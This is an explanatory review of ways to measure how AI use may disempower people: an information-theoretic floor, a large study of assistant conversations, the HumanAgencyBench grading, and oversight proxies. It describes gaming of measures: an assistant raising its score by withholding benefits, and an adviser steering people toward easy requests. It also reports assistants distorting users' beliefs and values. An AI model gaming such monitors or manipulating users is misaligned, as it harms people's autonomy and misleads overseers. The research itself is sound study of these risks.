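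The comparison with chance is the most useful feature. If the service instead gave everybody the same package, which satisfied 12 of the 16 goals, three-quarters of people would get what they want, assuming that they want each goal equally often. But the floor would be zero, because asking would make no difference. A customer satisfaction survey would not detect this milder version of gradual disempowerment, in which people remain well off while directing less and less of what happens.

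Estimating the floor also takes far less data than estimating a full table of actions and outcomes. With 1,000 independent cases and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. An error of that size shifts the floor by roughly 0.06 bits.

The data are hard to collect because every case needs a label for the goal the person was pursuing. A program can often check whether an outcome satisfied a clearly defined goal, but not whether the person had that goal. If a company infers goals from what people did, it will tend to conclude that they wanted what they got. People who have stopped asking for things don't appear in the records. An AI adviser could also raise the success rate by persuading people to ask only for things that are easy to provide.

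The result also depends on which goals are on the list and how the researcher divides the records into cases. The proof assumes that all goals are equally common, that each person has one goal per case, and that everyone involved can observe the full state. A busy public service meets none of these conditions exactly.

Another weakness is that the floor can rise when a service gets worse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the floor is positive when people do worse than chance, because systematic failure gives information about what they wanted. For the drinks machine that delivers the right drink 90% of the time, the floor is 0.65 bits. After somebody swaps the connections so that nobody gets the right drink, the floor rises to 0.86 bits. Anyone who uses the floor should therefore check that the success rate is above chance, and report both the floor and the success rate.

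This is one reason not to train an AI system to raise the floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the floor as a monitor, not a training signal, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. Under the formula, with success at 80%, reducing the number of goals that an outcome satisfies from 2 to 1 raises the floor from 1.72 to 2.50 bits, so an assistant could improve its score by withholding benefits that people hadn't asked for. It could reach the maximum of 4 bits by giving each person everything on the list except the thing they wanted.

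### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Other researchers study interactions between people and AI systems directly, without modelling a channel. In the largest such study, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for *situational disempowerment*, in which a person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't truly their own, or acts against their own values.

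A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the study mainly rates the *potential* for each problem. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort their view of reality. One language model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

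Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort reality.

The potential for distortion was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

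Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. A user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message the assistant wrote, then said they regretted it and that it didn't sound like them. These figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets something later may never tell the assistant.

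Classification errors could instead make the rates too high. If the procedure wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for 0.05% of all conversations, about two-thirds of the figure for reality distortion. In validation tests, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so there could still be many such errors. The researchers say that the method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

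They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't explain the whole increase. But users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but only weak evidence that AI was making people less able to run their own lives.

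Situational disempowerment also differs from a loss of empowerment. Sharma and colleagues say that it concerns outcomes, not capacities, and they allow that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation. A prisoner would count as empowered if they understood their position and acted on their own values, even with few options. Someone who lets an assistant write a public comment that misstates their view is situationally disempowered, even though they could have written it themselves. Rates of situational disempowerment could therefore fall to zero in a society where people had lost their jobs and their political influence, provided that they understood what had happened.

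### Grading the assistants

*HumanAgencyBench* tests AI assistants instead of observing their users. It covers six behaviours that its researchers consider supportive of human agency, with 500 simulated requests for each. One language model wrote and filtered the requests, and another graded each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting for faults. In the learning tests, for instance, a reply that gives the student a complete solution loses 7 points. The table shows average scores across 25 models available in 2025.

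| Behaviour | Simulated user | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Has an odd priority, such as preferring palindromes to money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a detailed paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Will act on whatever the assistant decides | 39.2% |
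| Encourage learning | Wants guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

A model can score well on some of the behaviours and poorly on others. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models also didn't always do better. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5%, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Neither result would show in an average over the six behaviours.

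People also disagree about what the right behaviour is. The researchers had 468 people assess 900 replies and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The grading model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, compared with only 0.32 between one person and the average of the others. The model therefore predicts average opinion fairly well, but that may be a poor guide to what supports a particular user. For example, a clarifying question helps someone who forgot a detail but slows down an experienced user who left it out on purpose.

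These scores do not measure any real person's influence. Each test is a single message in English, and nobody checks what a user could do afterwards. An assistant could score 100% while its users had no say in how their employer or government operated. The researchers discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to maximize. A developer who trained on it could easily produce an assistant that asked a question before every answer.

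### Why adoption figures cannot settle the matter

The easiest statistics to collect measure how much people use AI, such as the share of code it writes or the number of offices that have installed it. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that these figures don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If AI writes all of a company's code, its programmers may have lost control of the product, or they may be building things they could never have built alone.

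Suppose AI drafts 90% of the decisions at each of two benefits offices. In the first, officials read every draft and change the ones they disagree with. In the second, they approve every draft without reading it. Both offices have the same adoption rate, but officials have much more influence over the decisions in the first.

The post suggests several ways to tell the offices apart. Researchers could interview the officials, ask them whether they feel disempowered, or test whether people can predict what the system will do. They could also slip in faulty decisions that a careful official should catch, and count how many go through. This last test takes few resources and gives a clear number, which makes it one of the more practical proposals for workplaces where people are supposed to oversee AI.

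But passing the test doesn't guarantee real control. A commenter on the post objected that planted errors mostly reveal failures that testers already expect. An official may notice a fault and keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to a manager who takes months to respond. The test also doesn't measure capacity, since an official who approves everything unread would fail it but could still refuse.

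The post also expresses caution about formal measures. In its example, an AI hands somebody a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. Channel capacity would count every button, just as it counts cryptocurrency that a person has no feasible way to reach.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds the same gap in military AI. It says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework in this narrower field, and repeats the call for research to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. It suggests that once the concept is clearer, studies that follow the same systems over many years might detect a loss of control before the worst effects occur.

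Some researchers have proposed proxies for whole groups. *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy in the Decision Making* (2026) scores a group by how many of its members it consults on each decision and how evenly it spreads consultation among them. Many organizations could collect these figures from their own minutes. But the indices record only whether the group consulted a member, so a committee that asked everyone and ignored their answers would score as well as one that acted on those answers.

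*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how institutions lose their ability to govern as they rely on AI. It assumes they lose 8% of their capacity a year, and uses this and similar rates to estimate how long the loss takes to become irreversible. The rates come from research on other subjects, such as the knowledge companies lose when they outsource work. One of the sources behind the 8% figure reports that people who rely on AI lose 10–15% of a skill per month. Even 10% a month compounds to 72% a year, far above the 3–15% range the paper tests. Nobody has measured how fast any government is actually losing capacity, so a forecast in years based on these rates only illustrates how such a decline might go.
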